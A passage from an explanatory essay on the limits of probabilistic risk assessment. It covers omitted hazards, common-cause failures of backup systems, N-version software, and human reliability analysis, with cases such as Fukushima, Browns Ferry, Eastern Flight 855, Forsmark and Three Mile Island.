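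If the owner buys a third pump that fails independently one time in a hundred, the calculated frequency falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. The true frequency falls by only about 1%, because the flood disables the third pump too. Each further safeguard of this kind lowers the published figure and widens the gap between it and the real risk.

Omitting a hazard distorts the low estimates for new reactors proportionally much more than the higher estimates for old ones. A hazard that damages the core once in 100,000 years would add 20% to the American PRA mean of 5 in 100,000, but it would multiply the EPR's estimate of 7.1 in 10 million by 15.

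### Do people notice missing branches?

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people reviewing a risk analysis would notice what the analysts had left out. They published the experiment in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the full results. They showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six specific branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every hundred starting failures belonged to each branch.

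Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The psychologists warned both groups that the remaining categories probably did not cover every possibility. If the groups had fully accounted for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The psychologists then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

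| Group | People | Given to "all other problems" | Needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

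People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That slightly understates how much the mechanics adjusted. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, though they still did not correct fully for the missing branches.

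Forgetfulness is only one possible explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three: people may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Trusting an experimenter this way would be reasonable, but the same trust is dangerous in someone whose job is to check a PRA.

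The task also differed from real risk assessment, where a missing branch lowers the total estimated risk. Here the number of failures was fixed at a hundred, so a missing branch could change only how people divided them up. A second study by the same psychologists is closer to a PRA because people estimated how likely a car was to fail to start at all. Those who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one.

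### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A forgotten flood is one of many flaws that a risk calculation can contain. Ord and colleagues ask how far anyone should trust a very low estimate, given that its argument may have a flaw nobody has noticed. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

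P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the reported chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

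A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some serious errors never lead to a retraction. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get roughly 1 to 2% of doses wrong.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total is only two in a billion.

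One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Before it started up, physicists calculated that the risk of its producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The argument had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the alternative. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimate fell to below one in a trillion.

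For reactors, the accident record gives a rough value for the missing term. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the EPR's PRA is badly flawed, and that if it is, the reactor's accident rate equals the historical average of about 3 per 10,000 reactor-years. The overall frequency is then 3.7 per million reactor-years, five times the published figure. The same adjustment would raise an estimate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years by only 5%. The historical average is a pessimistic assumption for the EPR, which has more safety equipment than most of the reactors in the record, but even a rate ten times lower would add about 40% to the published figure.

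Ord and colleagues argue that although an unknown flaw could make an estimate too high or too low, an estimate of one in a billion can understate the risk by far more than it can overstate it. They accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as the odds in a lottery. They recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments, so that it loses its support only if all of them fail.

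Without such support, an extremely low estimate means little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, whatever the true risk is.

### Do the models catch up?

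Practitioners reply that analysts add new scenarios to a PRA as experience reveals them. After Fukushima, critics complained that PRAs had not predicted the accident. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the critics misunderstood such models, and he started the project that led Siu and colleagues to write their questions and answers on PRA.

Risk models have grown to cover more scenarios. The British EPR study, for example, includes shutdown and most external hazards, which many earlier studies left out. But if analysts had learned promptly from each event, floods should have become a standard part of reactor PRAs well before 2011. In 1999, a storm cut the grid connection at the Blayais plant in France and then drove waves into the site on top of a high tide. Flooding struck the Madras plant in India in 2004, and an earthquake hit TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007.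 Siu and colleagues write that many PRA specialists still did not treat external hazards as essential until Fukushima.

France had the most direct warning, from the flood at the Blayais plant. Twelve years later, ASNR's *Complementary safety assessments* listed the hazards in the PRAs for France's 900-megawatt reactors, the series that includes Blayais, as internal failures and fire. The PRAs still left out flooding, although the plant's owner had raised the flood defences by then.

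American experience also suggests that the models have remained incomplete despite the additions. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the precursors, or near misses, from 2000 to 2010. If those were as dangerous on average as the rest, the full risk would be about 1.4 times what the models captured. That would be a modest error, but ten years of near misses in one country are unlikely to include the rarest hazards.

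Five years after Fukushima, Siu and colleagues still considered it beyond normal practice to fully analyze hazards that strike together, such as an earthquake and the tsunami it causes. They also noted that no PRA had yet addressed coronal mass ejections, eruptions from the Sun that can disrupt power grids across a region.

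## Why did backup systems fail together?

A PRA can include the right accident but greatly underestimate its probability when analysts multiply the failure probabilities of a system and its backup even though one cause could disable both. Engineers call the failure of several supposedly separate components from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

The rule that always holds for two failures is

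P(both pumps fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The two-pump calculation used 0.01 for both the probability that the first pump fails and the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. If bad maintenance stopped the first pump, the second probability may be closer to 0.5.

Early nuclear estimates ignored the possibility that backup systems could fail together. Raju cites a 1966 calculation in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in a hundred years.

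### The beta factor

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It assumes that a fixed share of a component's failures, called β, comes from causes that also take out its twin. The remaining failures are independent. If each pump fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if the pumps were independent. The plant's accident frequency rises about elevenfold, from one in a million per year to about 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, and the independent double failures in the original calculation add little.

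Adding more pumps of the same kind does little to help:

| Identical pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The third pump lowers the risk by about 7%, whereas a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts a hundredfold reduction. The owner would gain more by keeping two pumps and halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, which would cut the chance of a double failure by 45%. Putting the pumps in separate rooms or having different crews maintain them could perhaps achieve this.

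The beta-factor model is too hard on the third pump, because it assumes that any shared cause takes out the whole group. The alpha-factor model, which most American reactor PRAs now use alongside a similar method, allows for shared causes that spare some components. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define each alpha factor as a share of failure events:

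αₖ = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events in groups of that size)

Suppose that groups of three pumps have had 100 failure events, of which 95 stopped one pump, three stopped two, and two stopped all three. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. About 11% of the individual pump failures (12 of 107) had a shared cause, but only half of those occurred in events that stopped all three pumps. The beta-factor model assumes that all of them did, so it underestimates how much protection the third pump adds.

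### Thirteen generators

Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup diesel generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them. Raju supposes that each generator has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year and that they fail independently. The chance of losing exactly 12 would then be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about one in 100 billion per year.

Raju offers this as a naive calculation, and the one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on assuming that the generators fail independently. With the same generators and a β of 0.1, the chance of losing all thirteen to a shared cause would be 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred per year, which differs from the naive result by a factor of about a billion.

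Neither answer includes an estimate of how often a tsunami will strike. Analysts derive common-cause rates mainly from everyday failures of pumps, valves and generators, and they may exclude the most extreme events. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes an event in April 2003 in which extreme conditions disabled diesel generators and water strainers at two neighbouring reactors. That event was not counted in the common-cause rates. Such a hazard must be modelled separately, with its own frequency, so a better value of β would not have fixed TEPCO's studies.

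### Location, maintenance and design

At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, backup systems failed together because of a fire where too many cables met. On 22 March 1975, workers were sealing a hole where cables passed through the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. They used a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the highly combustible seal caught fire and a draught carried the flames through the hole. The workers fought the fire on their side without realising it was spreading on the other.

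The Browns Ferry fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). Each safety function had two divisions of equipment so that one could work if the other failed, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both were failing. The operators lowered the pressure in Unit 1 until a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency system, could push water into the reactor. Neither core was damaged. In 1980 the NRC introduced rules on separating the cables of primary and backup systems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*.

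The three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet were far enough apart that no small fire could reach them all, but the same maintenance shift had worked on all three. On 5 May 1983 the aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. According to the *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, two mechanics had replaced a magnetic probe in each engine's oil line the night before. The probes collect metal particles so that technicians can spot a failing engine, and each probe needs two rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep the oil in.

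The mechanics usually took probes from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the seals already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them got three probes from the stock room. These came in closed packages tagged as serviceable, but they had no seals. One mechanic fitted probes to two engines and the other fitted the third, and neither checked for seals. They then turned each engine over for about ten seconds and saw no leak.

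The oil pressure in the middle engine fell, and the crew shut the engine down and turned back. Soon the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The captain put the odds of that really happening at "one in millions" and assumed that the gauges were faulty. The crew looked for a shared cause only in the instruments, asking maintenance staff whether the gauges had a common power source. The gauges did share one. Then the other two engines stopped, and the aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the middle engine and landed.

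The record of single failures would have supported the captain's reasoning. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 of these probes since October 1981. The NTSB listed twelve earlier cases of trouble with probes or seals, about one per 8,000 changes, and none had stopped more than one engine. If such faults were independent, three on one aircraft would occur about once in 600 billion sets of changes.

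A safety measure had also made the shared error more likely. After engine failures in 1981, the manufacturer recommended checking the probes more often, and Eastern went from checking them roughly every 90 flight-hours to every 22. The extra checks could catch a failing engine earlier, but they gave mechanics about four times as many chances to make the same mistake on all three engines. The NTSB also blamed managers for not acting on the earlier incidents.

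The backup power units at Sweden's Forsmark 1 reactor shared a design weakness, so physical separation and careful maintenance would not have prevented the failures there. On 25 July 2006, a disturbance in the high-voltage switchyard reached the plant's own electrical system. Four battery-backed units were supposed to keep essential equipment running through such events, but in two of them, according to the European Nuclear Society, the protective devices tripped in the wrong order and disconnected the output.

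Those two units also powered the speed measurement of two of the emergency diesel generators, so these failed to start automatically, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The disturbance that made the diesels necessary had also disabled half of them. The control room also lost many of its readings. The operators restored power by hand after 22 minutes, according to Analys.se's *Forsmarksincidenten* (2006), and the core had enough cooling throughout. The event would have rated level 1 on the international severity scale, but the notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation raised it to level 2 because of the common-cause failure. The owner later gave the diesels a secure direct-current supply.

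None of these events strictly shows that a risk estimate was wrong. Both nuclear plants avoided core damage, and the NTSB mentions no earlier estimate of the risk in its report on the Eastern flight. The events are better evidence of how hard it is to see the links between backups. The failures did not require unusual errors, and each backup looked separate on the drawing that mattered most to its designers.

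### Twenty-seven programs

Software is an extreme case, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Running three copies on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a bug. One proposed solution is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority result. If three programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in 100 million.

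Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases. If the versions were independent, their failures would coincide only by chance, at a rate that can be calculated from each version's own failure rate. Knight and Leveson found that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than predicted.

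Programmers working separately had made mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined these mistakes and concluded that small changes in how the teams worked, such as using different programming languages, would probably do little to prevent joint failures.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work, and stressed that it had tested one hypothesis, that the programs' failures were statistically independent. The experiment shows that nobody can calculate the reliability of the combined system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. The method may still be useful, because three programs that sometimes fail together may be safer than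 one.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the required reliability is very high. Confirming a joint failure rate of one per billion hours would take about a billion hours of running, or more than 100,000 years on one machine. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models can now write many versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. However, versions from one model could easily share its mistakes.

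### Did analysts set the shared-failure rates too low?

WASH-1400 probably underestimated the risk of backup systems failing together. In the official review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study's treatment of common-cause failure inadequate and thought that it might make the risk look too low. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires added almost nothing to the total. But they also found errors that made the risk look too high, such as giving no credit for the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low overall.

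Later analysts have had more data from Idaho National Laboratory, which reviews failure reports from American plants for the NRC and decides which failures had a shared cause. For failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0107, meaning that about 11 of every 1,000 failure events disable both pumps. This corresponds to a β of about 0.02. In the two-pump plant, that β would make double failures about three times as common as under independence, compared with eleven times for the β of 0.1 used above, which is high for modern American pumps. The share of events that disable both pumps depends on the cause, and is about 35 in 1,000 when the cause is the pumps' surroundings.

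These figures are based on few events. The NRC counted 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and only 74 of them disabled every component in the group. Diesel generators accounted for 23, and in ten of those the generators started but did not keep running. The total also depends on what analysts count, since Ma and colleagues' figures for a shorter period, 1997 to 2020, add up to 405.

Because analysts have so little evidence on any one component, they start from an average over many kinds of equipment and adjust it. When researchers instead used a separate starting point for each type of component, the estimates for pumps and generators fell by 10 to 70%, while some estimates for valves doubled. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Kelly and Hemphill tested several methods on simulated plant data and found that the one that worked best for very rare shared failures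 could also underestimate them if the failures did not fit its assumptions.

Common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and complete failures fell from five a year to one every two years. This does not by itself mean that β has fallen, because β is a share and would be unchanged if single failures fell just as fast. Rarer events also leave less data to analyze, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method.

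The modelled rates are difficult to check against the record because analysts fitted them to it. The NRC found a better test in plants with two reactors. Some of its models applied rates from single reactors to equipment in both, which treated generators at different reactors as if they were as closely linked as generators at the same one. NRC staff searched for failures that had affected two reactors at the same site close together in time and found only ten. They concluded that the models, as of January 2025, overestimated the risk of such failures, sometimes significantly, and recommended cutting most of the cross-reactor rates to a tenth of their value. For four diesel generators, that lowers the estimated chance of losing all of them from 4.6 in 100,000 to 4.6 in a million.

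The search could have missed some links, such as one component failing at each reactor for the same reason. Six of the ten events involved the strainers that keep debris out of cooling water. Ice or marine life in a shared water source can block the strainers at both reactors. In those cases, the NRC thinks the link between reactors could be as strong as the link within a single reactor.

The NRC's models also generally leave out shared failures of similar parts in different systems, such as valves or circuit breakers of the same type, and the NRC acknowledges that this understates the risk. The models usually treat emergency diesels and a backup generator of a different design as independent, although the same staff may maintain them all. In 1998, the packing failed on both an electric pump and a steam-driven pump at one plant, even though the owner had different kinds of pump partly to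 avoid losing both. The NRC advises against modelling that kind of failure explicitly because there are too few data for a useful estimate.

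## Why did operators act in ways the models did not foresee?

Operators can disable a plant's backups as thoroughly as a flood can, because they can start or stop every pump. Early risk analysts treated operators mainly as one more safeguard that might fail when needed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators turned down an emergency cooling system that was working, and part of the core melted.

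Operators can err by leaving out a required action (an error of omission) or by taking a wrong one (an error of commission). Analysts had a reasonable method for errors of omission long before they had one for errors of commission.

### From a task to a probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that estimates how likely people are to fail at required actions. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) described in a draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Rasmussen's team had used an earlier version of the method for WASH-1400.

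The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a base error rate for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and training. To account for time, the analyst usually uses a curve that gives the chance that a crew still hasn't understood the problem after a certain number of minutes. Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence, because someone who has failed at one step may be more likely to fail at the next.

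Suppose an operator has to open a valve and a supervisor has to check it. The base rate for forgetting the valve is 0.003, and the analyst multiplies it by five for stress, which gives 0.015. The supervisor would normally overlook the mistake one time in ten. If the two errors are independent, both people fail with a probability of 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.0015. But the supervisor may trust the operator, or the same alarm may distract them both. THERP offers five levels of dependence, where k is the supervisor's normal error rate:

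| Dependence | Supervisor's error rate after the operator fails | With k = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.0015 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0022 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0034 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0083 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.015 |

The choice of dependency level can change the estimate tenfold, yet THERP's dependency equations have no documented basis. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook recommended revising the equations when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

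Yang and Park tried to measure dependence from the errors of students who were raising a reactor's power on a simplified simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ran from 20% to 100%, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's low, moderate and high levels of dependence. These estimates are probably too high. Each comes from only one or two joint failures, and the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. The calculation also assumes a base error rate of one in 1,000, although the students failed at one step about a third of the time. For the pair in which that step came second, using the observed rate would lower the estimate from 53% to about 30%. Yang and Park call the work preliminary, and it doesn't yet give analysts better numbers.

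### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The steam generators need a constant supply of water to carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, and backup feedwater pumps started.

No water reached the steam generators, because a valve was closed on each of the two backup lines. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other, according to an account published by the American Institute of Physics. The operators found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident.

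Meanwhile, rising pressure had opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

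Two minutes after the turbine stopped, low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which began to replace the lost water. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the pressurizer's water at a set level, and they feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water. That would remove the cushion of steam at the top of the pressurizer, which normally absorbs changes in pressure. But with the relief valve open, the pressurizer could fill while the reactor was running short of water, because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressurizer.

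According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. Other investigators had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' action was decisive but thought this explained little, and looked instead at what had confused them.

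The operators at Three Mile Island had done better than the national average in the licensing process, according to BTW Media. It also describes an event in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there too, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interrupted the injection before they had closed off the leak. The core was not damaged. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake under the same conditions, which suggests that the conditions made it likely.

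### The branch that was missing

A 1970s analyst could have represented most of this accident. A relief valve that fails to close is an ordinary component failure. The closed feedwater valves involved a maintenance error and then a failure to notice it, and THERP suits both kinds of error. The misleading light is harder to represent. The analyst could include the operators' failure to close the backup valve behind the stuck one, but could not give it a realistic probability without knowing that the light depended on the power supply rather than the valve's position.

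The model had no natural place for the operators' decision to throttle the injection. An event tree has one branch for whether injection starts and another for whether it keeps running, and analysts fill these in from the failure rates of pumps and valves. In this accident the pumps worked, so the tree needed a branch in which trained operators deliberately turned them down. Procedures list the actions operators should take, but the harmful actions they might take are practically endless. To find the important ones, an analyst has to work out when a harmful action would look right. The stuck valve had also produced the high water level that persuaded the operators to cut the flow, so it would have been wrong to multiply the probabilities of the valve sticking and the operators cutting the flow as if the two events were independent.

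WASH-1400 had modelled two other reactors, so the accident did not directly test a model of this plant. But risk studies generally left out errors of commission, and continued to do so for years. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) still described these errors as a recognised omission from the recent risk studies of American plants.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 disturbances at the two-pump plant, the operators misread the situation, stop both working pumps and don't correct the mistake. With 0.1 disturbances a year, this adds 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents per year to the original estimate of 0.000001. Including this error raises the estimated accident frequency about a hundredfold, as including the forgotten flood did, and a third pump would again hardly reduce it.

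Operating experience would be slow to reveal the problem. A fleet of a hundred such plants has ten disturbances a year, so the error would occur about once a century. For the error to contribute less than the original sequence, crews would have to make it in fewer than one in 100,000 disturbances. The fleet would take 10,000 years to have that many disturbances.

### Crews in the simulator

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports the overall results of the largest test of HRA methods, which compared analysts' predictions with the behaviour of real crews at the Halden reactor simulator in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews took part, and thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions for fifteen possible failures. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the researchers who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

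The study used two accidents, each with a basic and a complex version. In the first accident, a tube broke in a steam generator, and the crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. All fourteen crews did this in the basic version, though one exceeded the study's time limit. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing. Seven of the fourteen crews exceeded the time limit, although all of them eventually isolated the generator.

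A later part of the scenario resembled Three Mile Island. Crews had to notice within five minutes that a relief valve was still leaking after they had closed it, and all seven crews who faced this problem failed. Their procedure took them straight on to other steps, so they were unlikely to check anything beyond the valve's own indicator.

In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crews had to start "bleed and feed" before the generators boiled dry. This cools the core by releasing hot coolant through relief valves and pumping in cold water. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges gave false readings, so the low readings that should have triggered the action never appeared. Seven of ten crews acted too late. Of the three that succeeded, only one had noticed the bad gauges. The other two had raised the pressure by their own actions, and the high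 pressure happened to meet a different trigger in the procedure.

Many of the analysts' estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. In the complex tube rupture, half the crews failed to isolate the generator in time. One team, using THERP and a simplified version of it called ASEP, had estimated a 2% chance of this failure. The team had assumed that crews following the emergency procedures would have nothing left to diagnose, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps.

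The analysts also disagreed with each other. Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, their estimates differed by about a factor of ten for the loss of feedwater and by up to about a factor of a hundred for the tube rupture. No method consistently gave cautious estimates, which is a problem for regulators, who sometimes use a supposedly cautious method to screen out unimportant errors.

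The study can't show how often crews fail in real accidents, because its designers made some scenarios deliberately difficult, set strict time limits, and ran the crews without one of their usual members. It also couldn't test low estimates of error rates well, because if no crew fails in fourteen attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01% and 13%.

### Different analysts, same method

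The Halden study mostly had one team per method, so it couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. A second study, at an American plant's training simulator, assigned nine teams to four methods. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers, as they would for a real PRA. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, summarise the results:

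| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the reactor coolant pumps' seals after losing their cooling | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start bleed and feed | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator, with no complications | 0 of 3 |

Most teams ranked the tasks roughly correctly, but many underestimated the hardest one. For most tasks, the highest of the nine estimates was about 10 to 30 times the lowest. For the easiest task, it was about a thousand times the lowest, the widest spread of any task, although every team agreed that this task was the easiest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has no agreed error rate for people working in good conditions.

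Teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. This was closer agreement than the first study seemed to suggest, but some of it was luck. In its full report, the NRC found that teams sometimes reached similar totals for different reasons. One team expected crews to misunderstand the problem, while another expected them to make mistakes in responding to it. A plant owner would need to make different improvements in each case.

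Small differences in analysts' judgment could greatly change the estimates. For the hardest task, assuming that the crew needed nine minutes instead of seven raised the calculated error probability from 1% to 100%. Two teams using ASEP interviewed trainers about the same crews, but one concluded that the crews' experience would help them and the other that their training was inadequate. Where the researchers could compare the analysts' time estimates with the crews' performance, the estimates were generally too optimistic. Boeing was also too optimistic about pilots' reactions in the 737 MAX.

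In the two-pump plant's original sequence, the accident frequency is proportional to the operators' error rate. If two competent teams' estimates of that rate differ tenfold, their estimates of the whole plant's risk will too, even if they agree about every pump.

### Searching for harmful actions

The NRC developed A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) partly to bring errors of commission into PRAs. Analysts search systematically for unsafe acts and for the plant conditions and human factors that would make each act likely, which together are called its "error-forcing context" (NRC, 2000). At Three Mile Island, the context was a high water level, a light that seemed to show a closed valve, and training that stressed the danger of going solid.

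The analyst therefore estimates how often the context arises and how often crews would then make the error, rather than how often operators stop working pumps, which sounds very unlikely. If one disturbance in 500 came with false readings that made running the pumps look dangerous, and half of all crews then stopped them, the result would be the one in 1,000 used above.

An NRC advisory committee welcomed ATHEANA but noted that it did not cover routine work that can start an accident, such as the work that accidentally drained reactor coolant at the Wolf Creek plant in 1994. ATHEANA dealt with what people do after an accident has begun.

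There is little direct evidence on whether ATHEANA finds the errors that matter. The Halden study's organisers told every team which failures to analyse, so the study did not fully test the search that distinguishes the method. ATHEANA's users identified many of the factors that troubled the crews. Their probabilities matched the tube-rupture results poorly. They matched the feedwater results closely, but by the time they analysed those scenarios they had seen how the crews behaved in the first set, and their panel included a former trainer who could recall how often crews had made particular mistakes. In the American study, both ATHEANA teams underestimated the hardest task.

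Methods that build detailed accounts of how a crew might fail, including ATHEANA and the French MERMOS, often described the crews' difficulties better than methods that rate a fixed list of factors, but they did not reliably produce better probability estimates. The NRC and the American industry's Electric Power Research Institute therefore began work on a successor, IDHEAS, to combine a detailed account of the crew's situation with more structured rules for turning it into a probability.

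The Halden crews also took harmful actions that the analysts had not been asked to predict. While cooling the reactor in the basic tube-rupture scenario, four of the fourteen crews released steam so fast that a protection system closed the steam lines, and three of those four did not immediately realise what had happened. The procedure they were following called for the maximum release. Researchers could test ATHEANA directly by asking analysts to list such actions before crews enter the simulator, then counting how many the analysts had foreseen.

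### Rescues

Models can also be too pessimistic about operators. The 1978 review of WASH-1400 criticized it for underestimating operators' ability to improvise. The Halden study is a clearer example. Seven crews started bleed and feed too late in the complex scenario, but all of them started it before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's dependence rules, which assign a higher probability to a second failure after a first, and their estimates were too high.

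Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, and the chance of seven successes in a row would have been below 1 in 128. Moderate dependence is harder to rule out, because each crew would have had at least a 1 in 7 chance of failing, and seven successes in a row would still happen about a third of the time.

The crews recovered because their information improved. Once the generators were dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault much easier to spot. The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to such changes and less to fixed factors, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure. THERP's rules cannot increase the estimated chance of success on a second action after failure on the first.

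Rescues are probably underrepresented in the evidence, because accidents are investigated more thoroughly than incidents in which the crew saved the plant. Still, rescues can't easily offset the risk from an error of commission that the model leaves out. In the two-pump plant, a crew that always restored cooling after both pumps failed would remove only the original one-in-a-million risk. The mistaken decision to stop the pumps adds a hundred times as much. To reduce the added risk to one in a million, crews would have to recognise their mistake and restart the pumps in time in 99 cases out of 100. At Three Mile Island, the operators eventually closed the backup valve and stopped the leak, but by then the core had been short of water for too long.

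## Can failures of management be put into the numbers?

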